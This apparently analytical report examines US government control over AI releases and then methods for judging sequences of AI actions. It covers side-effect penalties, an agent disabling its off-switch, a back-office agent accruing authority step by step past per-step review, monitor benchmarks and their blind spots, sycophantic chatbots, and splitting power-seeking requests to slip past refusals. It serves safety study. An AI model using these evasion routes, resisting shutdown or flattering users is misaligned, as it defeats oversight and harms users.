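| Supply-chain designation | One of the two, by the California court | The other, along with the appeals court's reading of the law |
| Pre-release access | 90 days became 30 before Trump signed | The review itself |
| Export controls | Lifted by 1 July | Anthropic's agreement to coordinate on future models and report malicious activity, and approval for users of Mythos 5 |
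| Limits on GPT-5.6 | Cleared on 8 July | OpenAI submitted a later model, Astra, for review |
| Secret framework | 132 pages of records released in September | The framework and key documents |

The table fits Leicht's description well. Suppose each of five measures adds 10 units of control and officials later take back 8 of them. Each measure looks mostly reversed, but total control has risen by 10 units.

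But the table lists only interventions, so it would look much like this even if Leicht were wrong. As with the education ministry's decisions, a fair test would also count moves away from government control, such as the May withdrawal and the 2025 repeal. There may be other such moves that never became public.

Most of the remaining measures would be easy to remove. A president can revoke an executive order in a day and a commerce secretary can lift controls by letter, whereas Hungary's new government needed a two-thirds majority in parliament to undo its predecessor's changes. Just Security argued in June that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit system that had no basis in statute. But courts can protect companies only if they sue, and a developer with a product ready to launch may prefer a twelve-day wait to a year in court.

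### Did one step make the next easier?

The strongest evidence that it did comes from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and a vice chair of the new task force. In October he agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, reports that Michael cited June as proof that the government would act, saying that Anthropic was under controls within two hours of refusing to pull back a model. The task force had just told companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Such a threat was easier to make because people had seen the government impose controls in June.

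OpenAI's behaviour supports the same conclusion. It complied with the request to limit the release of GPT-5.6, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news". Still, a common cause could explain much of this. The same officials were worried about hacking by both companies' models, and they might have made the same request of OpenAI even without the Anthropic shutdown. By September Altman was calling the review of Astra "productive". OpenAI may have changed its mind, found the process less burdensome than it feared, or decided that complaining was unwise.

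The appeals court majority held that a supplier's restrictions can count as a supply-chain risk without any hostile intent. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* predicts that this reading will extend the law to other American companies whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants. The ruling would therefore make the next designation easier to defend in court, unless the full court changes it.

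Export controls could spread in a similar way. Hoefer distinguishes two rules: one restricts a model only if it adds to what adversaries can already do, and the other restricts any model with a dangerous ability. The second rule could cover nearly every frontier model, and it is much easier for officials to apply because they don't have to know what every rival model can do. If officials settle on it through case-by-case decisions, each decision will make the next one simpler.

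More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders objected to the shutdown, senators demanded information about the framework, and members of Congress introduced bills. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) interprets the reversal as a sign that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar models were available elsewhere. In one simulated cyberattack that Krikorian cites, an early version of Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two. These numbers are too small to rank the models, but they make it hard to argue that only Anthropic's was dangerous.

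On this evidence, federal control over releases has risen since January 2025, and at least one step has probably made later ones easier. That control falls well short of capture because courts, Congress and the companies can still contest it. The sensible response for now is to limit the next intervention, for example by having emergency orders expire after thirty days unless officials produce new evidence, as the Atlantic Council proposes.

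### If the worry is concentration in companies

An assessor who fears powerful AI companies more than a powerful state would reach a different verdict on the same events.

| Step | Worry about the state | Worry about companies |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release review | Officials can delay any company they dislike | Companies no longer decide alone |
| Supply-chain ruling | Refusing the government becomes more expensive | A supplier can't dictate how the military uses its tools |
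| Unpublished framework | Nobody outside can contest a decision | Companies that officials have briefed gain an advantage over the rest |
| September accord | Most control stays outside government | Six large companies police themselves |

Before June, Anthropic alone chose the few dozen organisations that could use Mythos. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes companies setting access rules ad hoc while governments try to regain some oversight. Compared with that arrangement, review by an elected government looks like a correction. Two days before the shutdown, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had himself called for mandatory outside testing.

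The secret framework is a concern on either view. Officials briefed a handful of companies in August, and Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports fears that other companies will stay out because they know too little about it. Leicht adds that the safeguards that satisfied officials about Fable 5 can't work for models that anyone may download and modify. A standard built around those safeguards would favour companies that keep their models closed.

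The government and the leading companies can therefore both gain power at the expense of smaller developers, Congress and the public. A single measure of "government versus industry" would not show this, so it makes more sense to track separately how often officials can override the leading companies and how many developers can still release a frontier model.

### What to look for over the next year

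The task force's report on AI risks and the federal role is due around February 2027. Congress has several bills to consider, including proposals for a government "kill switch". Frazier (2026) warns in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is still unclear who could use such a switch, on what, and when. The table shows which developments would support each explanation.

| Explanation | Supporting evidence | Evidence against |
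|---|---|---|
| De facto licensing | A company that skips review faces export controls or another penalty | A leading company skips review and nothing happens |
| Half-reverted steps that consolidate power | Officials withdraw new measures but keep new duties each time | Old duties lapse, or Congress or the courts remove them |
| Real security needs | Officials publish criteria and restrict rivals with similar abilities in the same way | Restrictions follow political disputes more closely than test results |
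| Unconnected reactions | Interventions stop when incidents do, and officials don't cite earlier ones | Officials apply the same procedure to every major release |
| Growing company power | Fewer developers can pass review, and the accord's signatories choose their own overseers | Smaller developers get the same access to the process, and the auditors publish critical findings |

A year without new shutdown orders would be hard to interpret, because the government might have lost interest or every company might be clearing its releases in advance. In November the government was still withholding key documents, despite a September agreement that followed a lawsuit (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Unless it releases them, the best evidence will come from the next time a company other than Anthropic openly refuses a request.

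## Judging sequences of actions by AI systems

An AI agent that works through tools such as email and databases can gain access and authority gradually, through hundreds of small actions. A chatbot can become hard for people to do without, or help them gain power over others, through a series of individually reasonable answers. Anyone judging such a sequence needs a baseline to compare it with, as courts and merger authorities do. Researchers began comparing baselines for AI systems in 2018, well before today's agents existed.

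### Baselines for an agent's side effects

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding what it achieves. If designers reward an agent only for crossing a room quickly, it may knock over a vase on the way, because nothing in the reward mentions vases. Designers can't list everything an agent should leave alone, so Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a general penalty for disruption. At each time step the agent receives

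task reward − β × (deviation of the current state from a baseline state).

The number β sets how much disruption matters. With a suitable value, the agent walks round the vase, because breaking it would save only a little time, but still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette. The agent's behaviour also depends on the baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues compare three:

- The *starting-state baseline* is the world as it was when the agent began.
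- The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since then.
- The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

A starting-state baseline penalizes an agent for changes it did not cause, which gives it a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In one of the paper's small simulated worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer. The agent can reach its goal just as quickly without touching the dish. But once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty.

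The inaction baseline avoids that problem, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it causes another when the agent's task is to save something. In another simulated world, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it reaches the end and breaks. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, which researchers call *offsetting*.

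*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this, and Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant in a later version of their paper. This baseline penalizes the agent for each change once, when the agent makes it, and the agent gains nothing by reversing it.

However, the stepwise baseline has the same weakness as all per-step review when it is used to decide which actions to allow. Suppose an agent works in a company's back office, where staff decide 200 kinds of routine request. Each of the agent's actions transfers 4 kinds from the staff to itself. Meanwhile, managers hand 30 other kinds to an outside contractor for unrelated reasons. After the agent's twentieth action, the baselines show the following.

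| Baseline | Kinds of request that staff have lost | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 110 | Everything that changed, including the managers' decision |
| Inaction | 80 | The agent's whole contribution |
| Stepwise inaction | 4 | The agent's latest action |

A supervisor who allows any action that moves 5 kinds or fewer would approve all twenty. The published method has no such threshold. Its formula would penalize the agent for 4 kinds at each step, or 80 in total, but the agent would still take every action whose reward exceeded the penalty for that step. The method doesn't limit the total, so anyone who wants a limit has to add one.

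For gradual capture, the 80 is the best measure of what the agent has done, and the 110 measures how much authority the staff have left. Offsetting is less of a worry here than with the vase, because an agent that handed requests back to the staff would be doing what an assessor wants. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) makes this distinction between desirable and undesirable offsetting. It also points out that doing nothing is not always safe. For example, an agent that stopped halfway through moving a payroll database could do more harm than one that finished.

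Turner and colleagues also changed what the penalty measures. Their method gives the agent a set of extra goals and works out how far each action changes its ability to achieve them. The penalty is the sum, over those goals, of

|ability after the action − ability after doing nothing|.

The goals can be random. In simple grid worlds, five random goals were enough to make the agent avoid side effects that nobody had described to it. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that escapes being switched off becomes more able to achieve almost anything. A penalty for losses alone would not count that gain, or the gain from gathering authority.

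One example shows how a decisive step can look trivial. Operators will shut an agent down unless it disables its off-switch within two time steps. If the agent does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step, so disabling it now seems to gain only one extra step of activity, worth 1 unit. But staying on rather than being shut down is worth 250 units at the discount rate used in the experiments. The simplest version of the method failed this test. The fix is to simulate several more steps of inaction after each option and compare where the two paths end.

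Flo, who summarised related work for the Alignment Newsletter, described a drawback of looking ahead like this: penalising delayed effects makes it harder to avoid the incentive to offset. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted Turner's penalty to language-model agents, giving it a weight that rises after each bad outcome and falls after good ones.

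The early experiments used worlds small enough for a computer to work out what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Nobody can do that for a real company over six months. An assessor could instead compare the office with a similar one that has no agent, or keep a dated list of who made which decisions before the office started using the agent.

### Can AI models spot trouble in a whole record?

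Companies increasingly need AI models to check agents' work, because people can't read it all. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models do this. The model reads a complete record of an agent's work and answers "safe" or "unsafe". There are 1,000 records, 503 safe and 497 unsafe, averaging nine turns each. To create them, a generator chose a type of risk and a set of tools, then simulated the user, the tools and the agent. Five reviewers checked the results.

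The best performer, GPT-5.4, had an F1 score of 76.7%. F1 combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. GPT-5.4 caught 87% of the unsafe records, but almost a third of its alarms were false. It identified the source of the risk in only 34% of the unsafe records. Weaker models either raised many false alarms or missed many unsafe records. Llama-3.1-8B caught 90% of the unsafe records, but more than half its alarms were false. It would have done better by calling every record unsafe. LlamaGuard3-8B, a model built to detect unsafe content, caught 4%.

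Some of these records resemble gradual build-up, in that the agent gains a permission or a piece of information in an early episode and has a chance to misuse it in a later one. The outcome still depends on one designated step, where the agent acts on the earlier permission or information in the unsafe version and refuses or checks first in the safe version. GPT-5.4 judged 96% of the long records of this kind correctly, so the delay between preparation and harm did not seem to be what made records hard for it to judge.

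*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses 596 longer records, averaging 24 steps, in which nobody attacks or tricks the agent. The researchers reconstructed 60 of them from patterns in a company's safety audits. They made each synthetic unsafe record by inserting one to three faulty steps into a safe one. For instance, an agent might transfer money without confirming the recipient, or report that an email had been sent when the system showed that sending had failed.

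| Task (scores out of 100) | Trained people | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the record is unsafe | 91 | 80 |
| Find the faulty steps, to within three steps | 90 | About 60 |
| Find them and name the exact type of fault | 73 | Under 38 |

The researchers also cut the unsafe records off just after the first faulty step, which is closer to the position of someone deciding whether to let an agent continue. The best score for detecting risk fell to 64. That test had a different mix of safe and unsafe records, so the drop is only a rough guide, but it suggests that judging a sequence while it is still running is harder than judging it afterwards.

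Each inserted fault is a violation on its own, and a careful reviewer with the right context could have refused it. A model could therefore score perfectly on both benchmarks and still miss the back-office agent, whose twenty actions were all within its permissions. Stronger models have come out since these tests and probably score higher, but higher scores wouldn't show that they can catch a case like this.

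A test of gradual build-up would need records in which no step breaks a rule. Suppose each of two records shows an agent making 40 permitted changes to access rights. In the first, 38 changes give the agent more access and 2 give it less. In the second, 21 give it more and 19 give it less. The individual steps look alike, so a model could tell the records apart only by adding up the changes. Without the second record, a model that flagged every change of access as suspicious would get a perfect score.

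### What repeated conversations do to people

Conversations with a chatbot seldom contain anything that can be counted the way access rights can. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is kind, plausible and within the rules. Over many sessions, though, the assistant may keep confirming the same story until the person finds it hard to consider any other.

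They use the term *trajectory neglect* for when assessors underestimate harms that depend on a history of use because they concentrate on vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents. Assessors make this mistake when they conclude that a system is safe for months of use because nobody found an unacceptable reply in a sample. A tester who runs long conversations but grades only the last answer makes the same mistake.

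Li, Jiang and Liu argue a position and present no new data, and they are careful about what would count as harm. People often want advice to change them, and some studies have found that AI companions briefly reduce loneliness. A person who becomes more isolated while using a chatbot may be using it because of the isolation. They cite a four-week experiment in which the type of chatbot and conversation that researchers assigned had no significant effect on people's wellbeing. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the extra use may not have caused them, since researchers didn't assign the amount of use.

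In *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions used AI models to look for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The models flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment, or take over decisions that depend on the user's values. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, for instance by confirming that a user was the target of a conspiracy. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. For a service with 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000.

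These figures mostly measure potential harm. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of actions the user regretted in 0.018%. Both are probably underestimates, because people rarely return to a chat to report that the advice went wrong. The classifier's ratings were also approximate. Over 95% of them came within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels.

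In most of the conversations that could distort beliefs, the problem grew as the exchange went on, because users built on each confirmation. When users handed over moral judgments or decisions, the problem more often stayed level. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose, particularly from about June 2025.

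The cause of that rise is unknown. Conversations about relationships and other personal matters became more common, but the rate also rose within those subjects. New Claude models came out at about the same time, although the increase was spread over months. Users may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or different users may have begun leaving ratings. An assessor should investigate the rise but can't yet attribute it to the models.

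Users rated these conversations more favorably than average. A company that trained its models on such ratings could unintentionally make them a little more agreeable with every update, which is one way drift could happen. The researchers tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers in training, and found that its scores neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering replies.

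Privacy rules confined the study to single transcripts, which is its main limitation for judging sequences. A user who asks for fifty decisions in one chat would stand out, but the same user could open a new chat for each decision and be rated "mild" each time.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed the same people over time. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a chatbot that affirmed their views, a neutral one, a challenging one, or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in twelve sessions over three weeks. Because assignment was random, differences between the groups are good evidence of what the chatbot's style caused.

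| Outcome, affirming chatbot compared with neutral | Result |
|---|---|
| Gap between wanting advice from friends and family and wanting it from the chatbot | 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale |
| Satisfaction with real-life social contact | 5.51 instead of 5.70 out of 7 |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference |
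| Intellectual humility | No significant difference |

Both significant effects were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Satisfaction was also an exploratory measure, so that result needs replication more than the main ones do. The researchers suggest that small effects could still matter across hundreds of millions of users. That is possible, but a slight change in many people's satisfaction is very different from a dependency they can't end.

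The timing of the effects also matters, because a gradual build-up should widen the difference between the groups from week to week. The shift in where people wanted to get advice appeared early and then persisted, which looks more like a one-time change than a gradual one. Only the feeling of being understood by the chatbot grew over the sessions, and it grew faster with the affirming version. In a separate study of 592 people, a single conversation with an affirming chatbot made participants expect that being understood by a friend or relative would take more effort.

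The experiment may overstate the effects of ordinary chatbots, because the researchers instructed one older model to be affirming and chose topics where users were considering something unwise. It may also understate them, because the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations and the study ended after three weeks. When another 500 people tried all three styles, 55% preferred the affirming one, mostly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to. Simply offering users a choice of style is therefore unlikely to prevent the problem.

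### Requests for help in gaining power

A model can also help someone else carry out a sequence of actions. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) measured how often 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, refuse requests that would shift power. They wrote 576 such requests and 192 others that would not shift power but that models tend to refuse for other reasons.

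| Type of request | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| The user gains power and nobody loses it | 3.1% |
| Someone else loses power and the user gains none | 14.5% |
| The user takes power from someone else | 23.6% |
| No shift of power (the comparison group) | 20.3% |

All 24 models refused most often when the user would take power from someone else and least often when nobody would lose any. The refusal rate for requests to take power rose from 13.8% when the target was an individual to 41.3% when it was a whole society. Models were also less likely to help when the user claimed to be an AI agent. These patterns are sensible, but average refusal rates ranged from about 1% to 35% across models, so a user refused by one model may only need to try another.

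A high refusal rate isn't necessarily good, because it is ordinary to seek a promotion that displaces a manager or a licence that a competitor now holds. The requests in PowerBench leave out the means, so a model can't tell whether the user plans to compete fairly or cheat. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning, and models that could think before answering might respond differently.

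Every request was a single message, so the results don't show how models handle a sequence. Suppose someone splits an attempt to take power from a society into five requests that each look like harmless self-improvement. If models refused each one independently at the average rate of 3.1%, all five would get through 85% of the time, compared with 59% for the open request. Real refusals aren't independent, and some plans have no harmless-looking version. But the calculation suggests that refusing only open requests mainly stops people who don't disguise their plans.

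PowerBench offers one clue about sequences, because each request indicated whether the user was a newcomer, established or already dominant. This information is vital for judging gradual capture, since the same gain matters more when it goes to someone who already controls most of a market or a ministry. The user's existing power had no detectable effect on refusals within any of the three types of request, though refusals rose slightly with it when the researchers combined the types. Models seem to react mainly to the requested step, even when the message describes how much power the user already has.

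### Legitimacy as seen from inside one conversation

According to Martorell and colleagues, Anthropic says its models should not help concentrate power illegitimately, and OpenAI says its models should not erode civic participation. A rule about legitimacy still allows a model to help people gain power through elections, promotions and better products, but it requires the model to judge facts that may not appear in the conversation.

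Suppose an official asks a model to draft a rule that lets a mayor fill vacancies on the city's election board without a council vote. To justify the rule, the official says vacancies have delayed the board's work. On the ordinary democratic view of legitimacy, the model would need answers to the questions below.

| Question | What the conversation may show | What it probably leaves out |
|---|---|---|
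| Did the people affected grant this power knowingly? | The official's account of the council's wishes | Whether the council has seen the proposal |
| Can the mayor rewrite the rules alone? | The clause that the official wants | Other clauses that colleagues drafted elsewhere |
| Could people take the power back? | A formal right to repeal the rule | Whether the board would still run a fair election |

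If another official had used a different chat the week before to shorten board members' terms, the two rules together would let the mayor replace the whole board within months, but neither conversation would show this. The model is like the amnesiac self-torturer, who forgets each earlier turn of the dial, except that other people may also have taken some of the earlier steps.

The model can at least ask what else has changed recently and who could reverse the new rule. An honest official can answer these questions in a minute, and the answers may reveal a drift that nobody had noticed. The questions do little against someone deliberately planning a capture, who can lie or start a new chat. The model could also offer a draft with an expiry date or a council veto.

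### Who should watch the history?

Seeing more of a sequence requires someone to keep more records, and the records differ greatly in how private they are.

| Observer | What the observer can see | What the observer misses | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without memory | One conversation | Everything before it and alongside it | Low |
| Model with memory | One user's past conversations | Other users and other accounts | Moderate, since it stores personal details |
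| Organisation that runs an agent | All the agent's actions there | Actions in other organisations | Low, if it records only access and authority |
| AI company | Use of its own models | Use of rival models, and steps taken without AI | High |

The case for keeping a history is strongest for agents. A company can list every account its agent can open, every decision the agent can make alone and who can overrule it, then compare that list each month with a fixed baseline. This comparison would have caught the back-office agent well before its twentieth action, without anyone reading a private message.

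Monitoring personal conversations is much harder to justify. Suppose one user in 1,000 is slipping into a harmful pattern, and a detector that reads whole histories catches 90% of these users while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Among a million users, it would flag 900 people correctly and 9,990 wrongly, so about 92% of the alarms would be false. That error rate may be acceptable if an alarm only leads the chatbot to suggest another point of view. But if an alarm leads an employee to read the user's chats about a marriage or an illness, almost everyone whose privacy suffers would not have been slipping into a harmful pattern.

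Li, Jiang and Liu warn that concern about trajectories must not justify unlimited surveillance. They recommend collecting as little as possible, asking for consent, deleting records after a limited time and letting users see and correct what a system remembers. But deletion can limit research. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period, so the study of long-term trends had to rely on conversations that users had rated, which are less typical.

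Monitoring can also add to the concentration of power it is meant to detect. A company that can reconstruct what millions of people, firms and officials are planning holds an advantage over all of them, even if it began collecting the records for safety. An assessor should count each expansion of that monitoring as a step in the company's own sequence of actions, and ask who outside the company could end it.
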